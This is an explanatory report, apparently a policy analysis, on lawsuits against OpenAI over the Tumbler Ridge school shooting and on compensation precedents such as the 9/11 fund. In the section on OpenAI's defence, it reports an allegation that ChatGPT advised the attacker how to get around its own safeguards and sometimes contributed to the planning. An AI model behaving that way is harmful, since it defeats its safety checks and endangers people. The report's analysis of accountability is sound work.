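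*Tarasoff* also bears on the worry that liability would discourage companies from looking for warnings. The 1976 ruling covers what a therapist should have realised, so therapists could not escape liability by paying less attention. The 1985 law removed most of that advantage by limiting liability to threats that patients communicate. If a court applied only the narrower rule to AI companies, the safest policy for a company would be to have nobody read the conversations. Under the broader rule, companies would have reason to read far more of them. A legislature may be better placed to choose between the rules because it can hear from users as well as victims.

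Canadian law offers less help to the plaintiffs. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada allowed a psychiatrist to disclose that a man planned to kill sex workers in one part of Vancouver. The court accepted these sex workers as an identifiable group, which would help the students of a particular school, but it did not rule that the psychiatrist had to disclose the plan.

### How OpenAI defends ChatGPT

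According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The company says ChatGPT refused the attacker's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The plaintiffs claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI replies that the attacker complained about those updates, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent.

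If these figures are right, they are evidence against the claim that ChatGPT accepted whatever the attacker wrote. But a count of refusals is hard to interpret without the number of requests that ChatGPT granted. The allegation is also that it sometimes helped, and 1,800 refusals would not excuse a few answers that contributed to the attack. According to The Canadian Press's summary of a Mother Jones report, the chatbot advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards. If it did, the attacker may have later obtained some of the answers it had first refused to give.

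The figures may even help the plaintiffs on the negligence claim, because 1,800 refusals to a single user gave OpenAI many signals. It would be useful to know how many of the refusals came after the June ban, because refusals on the second account would make it harder to explain why nobody noticed that account. However, a refusal does not by itself alert staff, and most refusals presumably have nothing to do with violence.

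The drop in use weakens the claim that ChatGPT was still encouraging the attacker in the last months before the attack. But it also suggests that a dangerous user whom one company bans or frustrates can move to another, which is a reason to tell the police instead of relying on a ban.

### The Florida State University shooting

OpenAI faces similar claims over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. One plaintiff, whose husband was killed, says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In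 Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance in the Tumbler Ridge case because its employees had discussed the account. The failure to warn is therefore the stronger part of that case, while the Florida case relies more on what the chatbot contributed. The two cases could easily be decided differently. Courts might find that OpenAI had a duty in Tumbler Ridge because its staff had read the conversations, but none in Florida, which would again reward companies for not reviewing conversations. A Florida ruling that chatbot answers are protected speech would not bind the California court, but OpenAI could cite it there.

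Bond reports that before the September filings, NPR had counted more than 30 suits in US courts against OpenAI and other AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of the suits concern ChatGPT.

### Where the cases belong

OpenAI wants the court to send the Tumbler Ridge cases to British Columbia before any trial. The company says that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are there, beyond a California court's power to compel, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). It adds that the shooting raises questions about the province's policing, mental-health care, gun laws and schools, as Weichel reports, and that local judges and jurors are best placed to answer them.

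This argument is partly persuasive. The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether a call to the police would have changed anything, and the people who could answer that live in British Columbia. A trial there would also be easier for residents to attend. But the decision the plaintiffs complain about was OpenAI's, and its executives and internal records are mostly in San Francisco. The province, whose interests OpenAI invokes, has also chosen to sue in California.

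OpenAI has not always wanted Canadian courts to hear its cases. When Canadian news publishers sued it in Ontario, it argued that the court had no jurisdiction and lost, according to the publishers' lawyers in *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*. A suit over news articles raises different questions from a suit over a shooting, so OpenAI's position in Ontario does not make its argument here wrong.

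The choice of court matters so much because of money. The families' Canadian lawyer, John Rice, explained the difference to Mach:

| Claim | British Columbia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a child | Mainly lost financial support and expenses, so parents recover "almost nothing" | Also the loss of love and companionship |
| Pain and suffering of a survivor | Capped at roughly C$475,000 in 2026 | Generally no cap |
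| Punitive damages | Largest award in Canadian history C$1.5 million | US awards have reached billions |

Rice has an interest in making the contrast look stark, but the main points seem undisputed. Christopher Robinette, a professor at Southwestern Law School in Los Angeles, told CFJC Today that California caps wrongful death awards only in medical malpractice cases. The families' lawyers also say that the murdered children's estates cannot claim damages from OpenAI in British Columbia (CP24, 2026). This matters because in California the right to punitive damages after a death generally belongs to the estate, not the parents.

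The difference is greatest for bereaved parents. Canada's cap covers only pain and suffering, so in British Columbia the girl with the brain injury could still claim the full cost of her future care and her lost earnings. A parent whose child died has no such costs to claim, and the province's law largely treats a death as a loss of income, which a 12-year-old does not have.

Punitive damages matter more for deterrence. Rice pointed out that even ten times the Canadian record would be only C$15 million, while OpenAI raised more than $100 billion in its most recent funding round. Such an award is unlikely to affect the company's decisions. American judges often cut very large awards, as they did with the award against Exxon, so the families cannot count on anything near the US$1 billion that Edelson mentioned.

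Where the cases are tried could also affect what the public learns. In British Columbia, each side can normally question only one representative of an opposing company under oath, for up to seven hours. The US federal rules allow ten witnesses for a day each, and judges can allow more in either place. Plaintiffs who want to know who decided what in June 2025 may care about that difference as much as the damages.

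Under the American doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a court can send a case abroad. A leading case is *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), in which the relatives of Scottish people killed in a plane crash in Scotland sued the American manufacturers in the United States. The US Supreme Court let the case go to Scotland. It held that a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less weight than a local plaintiff's, and that less generous law abroad is ordinarily not a reason to keep a case. The court made an exception where the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all. The bereaved parents of Tumbler Ridge have an unusually good argument that this exception applies to them. The wounded and the witnesses do not, so a judge could in principle treat the groups differently.

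The plaintiffs can also cite *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), in which the federal appeals court that covers California let Indigenous Peruvians sue a Los Angeles oil company in California over polluted land and rivers. But a Californian environmental group was suing alongside them, which strengthened the argument for keeping the case in California.

Keeping the suits in California would not guarantee damages under Californian law, because the judge would still have to decide whose law applies. In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), the family of a Mexican man killed in a car accident in California sued Californian drivers. The California Supreme Court refused to apply Mexican limits on damages because those limits existed to protect Mexican defendants, and the case had none. The Tumbler Ridge families can likewise argue that British Columbia gains nothing from protecting a company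 in San Francisco. But the Tumbler Ridge deaths happened in Canada, whereas the death in *Hurtado* happened in California, and later Californian rulings have given more weight to the place of injury.

By early December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on where the cases should be heard or on whether OpenAI owed a duty to warn.

### The order on the chat records

The plaintiffs quoted the attacker's conversations in their amended complaints and in their briefs on where the cases should be heard, and OpenAI asked the court to seal that material. On 3 December Corley refused to seal it wholesale. According to The Canadian Press and Bot Mutiny, her order requires specific and compelling reasons for secrecy that outweigh the public's traditional access to court records.

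OpenAI gave three reasons for secrecy. The first was the RCMP's continuing investigation, but Corley noted that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy and that the province opposed it. The second was British Columbia's privacy law, which OpenAI cited only vaguely, and nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest in the month or more that the motions had been pending. The third was the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts companies from disclosing their users' messages. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. This could matter in other cases, because other AI companies might have hoped to use the same law to keep conversations out of court.

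The plaintiffs also asked to keep some material secret. Besides the passages on weapons and explosives, Corley agreed to black out references to living third parties. She refused to hide possible sexual content involving a minor, writing that a central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health. This suggests that the attacker's age will matter to the design defect claim.

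Corley ordered the plaintiffs to file the complaints and briefs publicly on 8 December, but the complete logs are a separate exhibit, and the parties still have to propose which parts of it should stay sealed. The public therefore gets the passages that the plaintiffs' lawyers chose to quote, and OpenAI maintains that the lawyers quote selectively. The full logs would be the best way to settle that disagreement.

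Even so, the lawsuits have produced information that requests did not. In September, British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). By December, the province had attached the complete logs to its own complaint. Global News' *ChatGPT allegedly wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter* describes a 90-page complaint that recounts the conversations in detail.

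Reading the logs would let the public see what OpenAI's reviewers had in front of them, which would help people judge whether the threat was credible and whether it pointed to the school. What the reviewers recommended, and who overruled them, if anyone did, is recorded only in OpenAI's internal messages, which the 30 witnesses are asking for. Residents will have little control over when they come across quotations from the logs in the news, and survivors of violence often want that control. No resident had asked the court for secrecy, but most are not parties to the case and may not have known that they could.

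### Results so far, and the residents with no claim

The survivors and families have not yet received any compensation through the suits. According to the premier, OpenAI withdrew from mediation. The company is contesting the claims. If the cases go to British Columbia, the families will have to start again there.

The suits have done somewhat better on accountability. Corley's order gives the public access to part of the record, and a named executive responded to the September allegations by publicly addressing who supervises the investigators. But no court has found OpenAI at fault, and no executive's sworn testimony has become public.

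The suits have done little to win acknowledgment from OpenAI. Altman apologized after the March claim but before the California suits for a step OpenAI had not taken, and OpenAI has since argued in a motion to dismiss that it had no legal duty to take it. These positions are consistent, since a company can regret a choice that the law allowed, but to a bereaved parent the motion may seem to take back part of the apology.

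OpenAI has changed some of its practices, but it announced its looser criteria for calling the police before anyone sued. A ruling that OpenAI owed a duty to warn would do more to prevent harm, because every AI company in California would know it could be held to the same duty.

Most people in Tumbler Ridge are not part of these suits, though some could still sue. In California the deadline for an injury claim is generally two years, and for children the two years start only when they turn 18, so a student who was 12 at the time of the attack would have until age 20. But other residents probably have no claim. In *Thing v. La Chusa* (1989), the California Supreme Court limited claims for the shock of seeing someone else hurt to close relatives who were there and knew what was happening. That rule would exclude a parent who spent the day waiting for news of a child who came home unhurt, a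 student who stayed home ill, and a neighbour who has been afraid ever since.

Shopkeepers who lost trade would face a similar barrier. After a gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015 drove thousands of people from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's highest court rejected the claims because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. The judges accepted that the losses were real but saw no sensible way to decide which businesses in a damaged local economy should be compensated.

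## Governments suing on a community's behalf

Most people in Tumbler Ridge have no claim against OpenAI that a court would hear, but their governments can sue. On 21 September 2026 British Columbia filed a cost-recovery suit against the company, a type of lawsuit in which a government claims back public money it spent because of a company's wrongdoing. Nine American states have also sued OpenAI this year, on other grounds. These suits can cover losses that no individual could claim. Whether the community receives any of the money depends mostly on terms that governments have often failed to set.

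### How a government gets into court

A government usually can't recover the cost of responding to a disaster from whoever caused it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), an Arizona city sued a railway for the cost of evacuating residents after tank cars derailed. A federal appeals court held that the public normally bears the cost of such emergency services unless a legislature decides otherwise. Governments have found several ways around this rule.

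An American state can sue as *parens patriae* ("parent of the country") to protect the health or prosperity of its residents in general. In *Snapp v. Puerto Rico* (1982), Puerto Rico sued Virginia apple growers for favouring foreign workers over Puerto Ricans. The US Supreme Court held that a government suing this way must have an interest beyond those of the particular workers, and that the harm must affect a substantial part of its population. Fewer than 800 jobs were at stake, but the court also counted the indirect effects of discrimination on other Puerto Ricans. A state could therefore plausibly sue over harm centred on one small town.

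British Columbia probably can't sue on its residents' behalf in the United States. When Mexico sued a Maine egg farm on behalf of Mexican workers, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that a foreign government cannot act as *parens patriae* without a clear signal from the Supreme Court, Congress or the president. That ruling doesn't bind courts in California, but a foreign government has a better chance if it sues for its own losses.

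The Alaska Natives' public nuisance claim over the Exxon Valdez spill failed because their injury was the same in kind as everybody else's. A government can sue for public nuisance without a distinct injury if it shows an unreasonable interference with a right the public holds in common, and it can ask the court to make the defendant pay for removing the hazard. Ten California cities and counties won such a case against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous. An appeals court largely upheld the victory in 2017, and the companies settled for $305 million two years later.

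Other courts have been less receptive to nuisance claims. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million award against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, ruling that nuisance law does not cover the making and selling of lawful products. Nuisance law also suits continuing hazards, so a claim about how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users in general would fit it better than a claim about one decision not to call the police.

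Consumer-protection laws let a state attorney general sue a business for unfair or deceptive conduct. The state usually doesn't have to prove that any particular customer relied on a false statement or was harmed by it. California's main statute allows a penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation, so a misleading claim that reached 100,000 people could in theory cost $250 million, even if nobody lost enough to make hiring a lawyer worthwhile. Judges decide how to count violations and usually award far less than the maximum.

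A legislature can also pass a law authorizing such a suit. British Columbia's Tobacco Damages and Health Care Costs Recovery Act (2000) lets the province sue tobacco companies for the cost of treating smokers as a group. The province can rely on statistics and doesn't have to identify individual patients. If it spent C$100 million a year on lung cancer and smoking caused 85 percent of the cases, it could claim C$85 million. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the Act in 2005, even though it covers conduct from before it became law.

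The province passed a similar statute on opioids in 2018. In March 2024 it introduced a broader bill, aimed partly at social media companies, and shelved it a month later when several of them agreed to talks. A statute like that for AI could help with harm spread over many users. It would add little in Tumbler Ridge, because the dispute there is whether one call would have stopped one person, which can't be determined from statistics.

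### British Columbia against OpenAI

The plaintiffs are the province and School District 59, according to The Boundary Sentinel's *B.C. sues OpenAI over alleged failure to warn police*. The district runs the public schools in Tumbler Ridge. The province and the district filed in federal court in San Francisco, where the families' cases are pending.

The province's main allegation, like the families', is that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leaders refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province wrote in its complaint, according to Weichel. The word "could" is cautious, and the province will eventually have to show that a call probably would have prevented it. The province also alleges that OpenAI "proudly represented that ChatGPT was safe" when its protections were inadequate and unenforced. That allegation resembles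 a consumer-protection claim and doesn't depend on what the reviewers said in June 2025. OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn anyone.

In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, written in July before the filing, Lee said the province's comparison with its opioid litigation showed that the case would be a claim for the government's own costs, not for grief. The largest cost officials have named is the new school, which they have said the proceeds would help build.

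The Flagstaff rule is an obstacle to recovering police and ambulance costs, and Californian courts have taken a similar view. Claims for the cost of treating the wounded may also fail, but for a different reason. In 2001 a federal appeals court rejected claims by Guatemala, Nicaragua and Ukraine for the cost of treating smokers, because the governments had lost money only as a consequence of other people's injuries.

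The province's best claim is for the school, because the school's owners can say the loss is their own, which is probably why the district is a plaintiff. But the attack left the building standing, and demolition began in the summer because the community could not be expected to use it again. Courts usually limit damages for a building to its lost value or the cost of repairing it, whichever is lower, and either would be far less than the price of a new school. The plaintiffs may therefore have to persuade a judge that a mass shooting can ruin a structurally sound building. One clearly did in Newtown, which also demolished Sandy Hook Elementary. Connecticut's taxpayers spent about $50 million on the replacement.

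Mexico brought a comparable suit against American gun makers over the cost of cartel violence, and the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 2025. But the ruling rested on the federal law that shields gun companies, and OpenAI cannot invoke that law.

The province describes its case as separate from and parallel to the 37 existing claims. Attorney General Niki Sharma told reporters that the province had followed the families to California and said, "We want to be there to support them" (Strickland, 2026, *B.C. Government Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI in California Court*). The two sets of lawyers are in close contact, and the families' firm has welcomed the suit. Premier David Eby had earlier said the province would join the litigation only if doing so did not interfere with the families' access to justice, The Canadian Press reported.

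The province's involvement helps the families. OpenAI argues that the cases belong in British Columbia partly because they concern the province's own institutions, and that argument is harder to make when the province itself is asking the San Francisco court to keep them. The province can also fund a long case without needing a payout. The risk is that OpenAI settles with the government first, on terms that keep its documents private, and then tells the public that it has resolved the matter with Tumbler Ridge.

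### The American attorneys general

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it is conducting a separate criminal investigation, Bond reports. Eight more attorneys general sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, October 2026) reports their allegations that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

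These suits avoid the hardest parts of the Tumbler Ridge litigation. A state that argues deception has to prove that OpenAI misled the public about its product, but it does not need to establish a duty to warn or prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. The drawback is that liability depends on what a company promised, so a developer that promised less could be just as dangerous and legally safer.

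Nobody in Tumbler Ridge will receive money from these cases, since each attorney general acts for one state's residents and penalties normally go to that state. People there could still benefit if a court ordered changes to how ChatGPT treats minors and OpenAI applied them everywhere.

Attorneys general can also act without suing. After an AI security breach at OpenAI, a coalition of them sent the company a letter citing consumer-protection and privacy laws. They demanded that OpenAI preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing and stop the testing that led to the breach unless it could show such tests were safe (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). A letter can't compel anything, but it is easy to send, and a company that destroys documents after receiving one takes a serious risk.

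### Where the money went

When British Columbia announced its suit against OpenAI, it compared the case to earlier ones against tobacco, opioid and vaping companies (Omid, 2026, *BC government suing OpenAI over Tumbler Ridge mass school shooting*). The completed tobacco and opioid settlements are the best guide to what happens once a government wins.

| Settlement | Total | Rule on how governments spend their share | Paid directly to individuals |
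|---|---|---|---|
| US tobacco, 1998 | About $206 billion over the first 25 years | None | Nothing |
| US opioid distributors and Johnson & Johnson, 2022 | $26 billion | At least 85% on responding to the opioid crisis | Nothing |
| Purdue Pharma (opioids), 2025 | $7.4 billion | On responding to the opioid crisis | Up to $865 million |
| Canadian tobacco, 2025 | C$32.5 billion | No duty to spend it on reducing smoking | About C$6.8 billion |

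In the 1990s American states sued cigarette makers for the cost of treating smokers. Forty-six of them reached a joint settlement in November 1998, and the other four had already settled separately. The US Government Accountability Office's *Tobacco Settlement* (2007) examined how the 46 states used the payments between 2000 and 2005. They allocated 30 percent to health care, 23 percent to covering budget shortfalls and 3.5 percent to tobacco control. Some of the money also went to tobacco growers and to regions that depended on the crop.

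*Broken Promises to Our Children*, an annual report by the American advocacy group Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, has found in recent years that states spend less than 3 percent of their tobacco revenue on preventing smoking. The group chose this figure to look bad, since the revenue includes tobacco taxes as well as settlement payments. The share would be closer to a tenth of the settlement payments alone, which is still little for money that states won by pointing to the damage smoking does.

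The payments also rise and fall with cigarette sales, which gave states a reason to want the companies to prosper. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict won by smokers. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its settlement payments. Less than five years after settling with the company on the public's behalf, more than 30 states supported its request for a smaller bond.

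The settlement still did some good, regardless of how state legislatures spent the money. It banned cartoon characters and most billboards from cigarette advertising, and the largest companies raised the price of a pack by 45 cents on the day the states signed, which probably put off some young smokers. The litigation also brought millions of internal industry documents into public archives.

The lawyers who negotiated the opioid settlements had the tobacco settlements in mind. Makers, distributors and sellers of opioid painkillers have agreed to pay more than $50 billion, most of it to state and local governments, and the main agreements list acceptable uses such as treatment and overdose-reversal drugs. But the rules are easier to satisfy than they look. KFF Health News found that Scott County, Indiana, had put about $250,000 toward the salaries of its health director and ambulance staff,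 which it would normally have paid itself. The spending probably complied with the rules, but residents got little they would not have had anyway. The largest agreements also require public reports only on money spent outside the acceptable uses, so outsiders have struggled to track the rest.

Individuals did worse, and people whose relatives died got nothing directly from the agreement with the distributors and Johnson & Johnson. The plan for Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, sets aside at most 12 percent of the total for individual victims. Patients with a long enough prescription could expect roughly $16,000 and those with shorter ones about half that, before legal fees. People who could not document a prescription, including many whose addiction began with pills from a friend or a dealer, stood to receive nothing.

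Canada's smokers got a larger share because some of them had sued on their own. Quebec smokers filed two class actions in 1998 and won about C$15 billion in 2015. When the companies lost their appeal in 2019, they sought protection from their creditors, and everyone with a claim had to negotiate over what the companies could pay. The Quebec smokers, who already had a judgment, will receive about C$4.25 billion, while smokers in the rest of the country, who had none, will share about C$2.5 billion. The provinces and territories will receive more than C$24 billion, and about C$1 billion will go to a foundation for research into tobacco-related disease. The Canadian Cancer Society and other health groups objected that the plan did little to reduce smoking.

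British Columbia first sued the tobacco companies in 1998, and the plan took effect 27 years later, in 2025. Many of the smokers died in the meantime. Sharma has warned that the case against OpenAI will "take time", according to The Standard. If it also took 27 years, a 12-year-old survivor of the attack would be 39 when it ended, though a suit over one event and one company should be much quicker.

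### Whether the town would gain

Governments can claim for a lost school when no parent can, and they can carry a case for years without wearing down the people they represent. A province with subpoena power may also get documents released that a family might have to give up in a settlement. But the promised benefit to Tumbler Ridge is less clear. British Columbia and Ottawa have already committed C$100 million each to a new school and health centre, according to Burnaby House, so the town should get its school whether or not the province wins.

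If the province recovers C$60 million toward the school and uses it to cover what it has already promised, taxpayers across British Columbia save C$60 million and the town gets the same building. That would not be improper, but describing the money as help for Tumbler Ridge would be misleading. If the province instead put the money into a trust that earned 4 percent a year above inflation, the town would have C$2.4 million a year, or about C$1,000 per resident, for counselling, youth services or whatever else it chose.

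A government's claim for its costs can compete with survivors' claims. Under British Columbia's Health Care Costs Recovery Act, an injured person who sues a wrongdoer must normally also claim what the province spent on their treatment, and that money belongs to the province. It is unclear whether this duty applies to a suit in California. If it does, the family of the girl with the brain injury would be negotiating partly for the province, and any part of a fixed settlement that went to the province would reduce their share.

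Officials also have their own reasons to settle. Three days before he left office, Governor Arch Moore settled West Virginia's suit over Buffalo Creek without giving the people of the hollow a say. The settlement was for $1 million, one percent of what the state had asked for.

British Columbia's own conduct is also in question. The RCMP, which polices Tumbler Ridge under a contract with the province, returned guns it had seized from the attacker's home. The province also runs the mental-health system, and Canadian Occupational Safety's *Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits against OpenAI unfold alongside new details* reports earlier apprehensions of the attacker under the Mental Health Act. MLex quotes OpenAI as telling the court that the suits will "overlap with Canada's ongoing examination of its own institutions". A coroner's inquest into the deaths is coming.

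A government can be partly to blame for a harm and still have a good case against a company. In 2014, officials appointed by the state of Michigan switched the city of Flint to a new water source, and lead leached into the supply. The state sued two engineering firms that had advised the city, and it later paid about $600 million to settle separate lawsuits by residents. If residents had relied on the state to represent them, nobody would have sued the state, which paid the most.

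Money sharpens this conflict in Tumbler Ridge. If California's law applies, a jury can reduce a plaintiff's damages in proportion to its own fault, so a province found 30 percent responsible for a C$60 million loss would recover C$42 million. The families have a similar problem. California makes each defendant pay for grief and suffering only in proportion to its share of the blame, so any blame OpenAI can shift onto the police or the health system reduces the parents' award. Both sets of plaintiffs therefore have a financial reason to play down what provincial agencies did. Some parents will want to know exactly why the guns were returned, even if the answer reduces their award, and they can't rely on the province to ask.

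### Terms that would tie the money to the town

British Columbia could settle some of this now, before it recovers any money. The simplest step would be to make its promise about the proceeds binding, for example through a statute or a trust deed, because a later government under pressure to balance its budget could abandon a promise made at a news conference.

The trust would need a rule against using its money to replace existing funding, which Scott County's example shows is an easy way around any list of approved uses. The C$200 million the governments have committed is a convenient baseline. Any money recovered from OpenAI would have to pay for something beyond what that commitment covers. Otherwise, the province should say openly that it is reimbursing taxpayers, and by how much.

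The Exxon Valdez settlement is a working model. In 1991 Exxon agreed to pay the federal and Alaskan governments $900 million, and a court decree required them to spend it on restoring the natural resources the spill had damaged. Six federal and state trustees decide unanimously and in public how to spend it. They have used the money to buy and protect hundreds of thousands of acres of habitat, and the legislature could not divert it to roads or tax cuts. But because the decree defined the harm as damage to nature, the fund did little for the distress in Cordova. The terms for Tumbler Ridge will also have to define the harm, and a deed that mentions only a school would again define it too narrowly.

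The trustees should include people the town has chosen, with seats for the bereaved and for students, and they should publish every payment. Families and survivors should also be paid before the province, which could promise to collect nothing from OpenAI until their claims are settled and to waive its share of any award for their medical care. OpenAI has so much money that the order of payment may never matter, but Purdue, Remington and the Canadian tobacco companies all ended up in insolvency proceedings.

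The province should also refuse any settlement that keeps OpenAI's documents secret. Unlike a family that needs money for a child's care, British Columbia can afford to hold out, and it told the public it was suing to get answers.

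## Compensation funds and reparations to whole communities

The province and the families may spend years arguing over whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. The administrators of a compensation fund would not have to settle that question, because they pay everyone who meets set criteria, without proof that anyone was at fault. Collective reparations, meaning redress for a community as a whole, can include people who suffered no injury of their own. Either could reach residents of Tumbler Ridge whom a court would turn away, if the rules include them.

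### The 9/11 fund and its formula

The best-documented fund is the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, whose claimants told Hadfield how hard it was to choose between money and a lawsuit. Congress created it 11 days after the attacks, in a law meant mainly to keep the airlines in business. The law limited the airlines' liability to their insurance coverage and offered the injured and the bereaved money from the US Treasury if they gave up the right to sue. The Attorney General appointed a lawyer, Kenneth Feinberg, to write the rules and set the awards. Feinberg could not consider who was at fault, and claimants could not appeal an award to a court.

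For each death, the standard award was:

lost earnings + $250,000 for the victim's suffering + $100,000 for a spouse and for each dependant − payments from other sources

The Department of Justice's *Victim Compensation Fund Frequently Asked Questions* (2004) explains how staff estimated lost earnings. They took the victim's income after tax, added benefits such as a pension, and projected the total over an average working life with regular raises. They subtracted 3 percent for the risk of unemployment, along with the share the victim would have spent on themselves, and converted the rest into a single sum. The standard calculation ignored income above $231,000 a year, which only 2 percent of earners exceeded. Staff also deducted life insurance, pension and government benefit payments, but not private charity.

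The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund's *Claim Summaries* gives some real awards, including one for a married broker aged 34 who earned $82,000 and had one dependant. The summary lists only the deductions and the final award, but the fixed sums are known, so it is possible to work out the rest:

| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Lost earnings | $2,037,046 |
| The victim's suffering | $250,000 |
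| Spouse | $100,000 |
| Dependant | $100,000 |
| Payments from other sources | −$466,000 |
| Paid to the family | $2,021,046 |

The lost earnings are almost 25 times the broker's salary. By the same calculation, the family of a 36-year-old project manager who earned $231,000, and who was also married with one dependant, lost about $3.97 million in earnings. The fixed sums were the same for both families.

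*Final Report*, by Feinberg, Biros and colleagues, says the fund paid $7.05 billion over 33 months to the families of 2,880 people who died and to 2,680 people who were injured. Claimants waited about six months on average for a decision. Running the fund cost $87 million, or 1.2 percent of what it paid out, and the figure would be only about 1.3 percent if it included the market value of the work Feinberg's firm did for free. An injury lawyer often takes a third of the payout. The comparison is a little unfair, since many claimants also had free lawyers, but it shows how much a fund can save by not arguing about fault.

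Almost all the bereaved families joined the fund, which Feinberg and colleagues treat as evidence of success. However, Congress had made suing less attractive by limiting what the airlines could owe. High participation in a fund for Tumbler Ridge would likewise be weak evidence of success if the alternative were a lawsuit in British Columbia, where a bereaved parent can recover almost nothing.

### Unequal awards and people left out

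Many families thought the formula valued some lives more than others. Firefighters' widows asked Feinberg why a stockbroker's widow should receive more. Awards for a death ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million. The average was about $2.3 million for a man and $1.4 million for a woman, even though staff applied figures for men's working lives and raises to everyone to avoid disadvantaging women.

The formula made awards much less unequal than incomes. Eight victims had earned $4 million or more a year, and their families received $6.4 million on average. Families of victims who had earned under $25,000 received about $1.1 million. Incomes in the two groups differed by a factor of at least 160, and awards by a factor of about six. This was probably little comfort to families whose neighbours received more.

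Some families also objected to the deductions because they penalised people who had bought life insurance. One business official's family lost more than a third of its award this way.

Feinberg came to favour paying the same amount for every death. That would be faster, and families would have less reason to feel that the government valued their relative less than others. But a flat sum would cover a much smaller part of some families' losses, and an amount generous to everyone would be expensive.

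The problem would be smaller in Tumbler Ridge, because five of the dead were children with no earnings to compare. For children, the 9/11 fund assumed the average American income, $32,864 in 2000, so their parents were compensated for a full working life of lost earnings. A fund could reasonably pay the same amount for each death and then pay for medical care according to need. The girl with the brain injury might receive far more than any bereaved family, but the difference would reflect the cost of her care.

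Deciding whom to include is harder. The 9/11 fund covered only people the attacks killed or physically injured at the crash sites. Under that rule, neither the 30 people who sued as witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting nor anyone else without a physical injury would receive anything.

Dixon and Stern (2004), in *Compensating the Victims of 9/11*, calculated that businesses and individuals harmed by the attacks received $38.1 billion from insurers, governments and charities. Businesses got $23.3 billion, mostly from insurance. Civilians who died or were seriously injured, and their families, got $8.7 billion, or $3.1 million per recipient. Emergency responders who died or were seriously injured, and their families, got $1.9 billion. Local residents, workers, people with emotional trauma and people who had breathed in the dust together got about $3.5 billion. Some interviewees thought workers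 and small businesses should have received a larger share.

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund also closed too early. Claims were due by December 2003, but many people fell ill from the dust later, and Congress reopened the fund in 2011. From then until the end of 2025, it awarded more than $16.8 billion to over 71,000 people, more than twice what the original fund paid. It will accept claims until 2090. Psychological injuries can also appear late, especially in children, so a fund for Tumbler Ridge should stay open until the youngest students are well into adulthood.

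### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Feinberg's staff started with a list of the dead, but when a government or company makes thousands of bad decisions with the help of software, nobody has a list of the victims. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best example of a government trying to compensate victims without such a list.

The Dutch tax office pays parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The country's data protection authority later found that the model had unlawfully used nationality as an indicator. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that about 11,000 parents also faced extra checks because they had dual nationality.

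The model only picked out people to check, and officials did much of the damage. Herstel Toeslagen, the government's website for affected parents, describes how the tax office would investigate a childcare provider, stop the benefits of every parent registered with it, and only then ask the parents for evidence. Officials often lost or mishandled what parents sent in. Parents missing a receipt for one month could have to repay the benefit for the whole year. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, an official at the tax office, wrote a memo saying that stopping the benefits was illegal and that some parents should receive compensation. The memo led to no action, and the public learned of it only in 2020.

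That December, the government promised at least €30,000 to each affected household, planning to pay quickly and calculate exact losses later. Herstel Toeslagen's *Catshuis Childcare Benefit Scheme* sets out the terms. Parents qualified if a first check found that the tax office had wrongly stopped or reclaimed at least €1,500. Those who had lost more than €30,000 could get the rest after a full case review, and those who had lost less could keep the difference.

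Payments and reviews were slow. The government had expected several thousand victims, but more than 69,000 people applied. By July 2022, 21,725 parents had received the €30,000. The national ombudsman complained of layers of rules and said some parents could not expect help until 2026 (DutchNews.nl, *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’*, 2022). In 2024 officials were still working through thousands of objections and offered one-off payments of €5,000, which critics saw as an attempt to buy parents out (Universiteit Leiden, *Outcry over unorthodox measures*, 2024). In January 2025 an official committee warned that full recovery could take 15 to 20 years.

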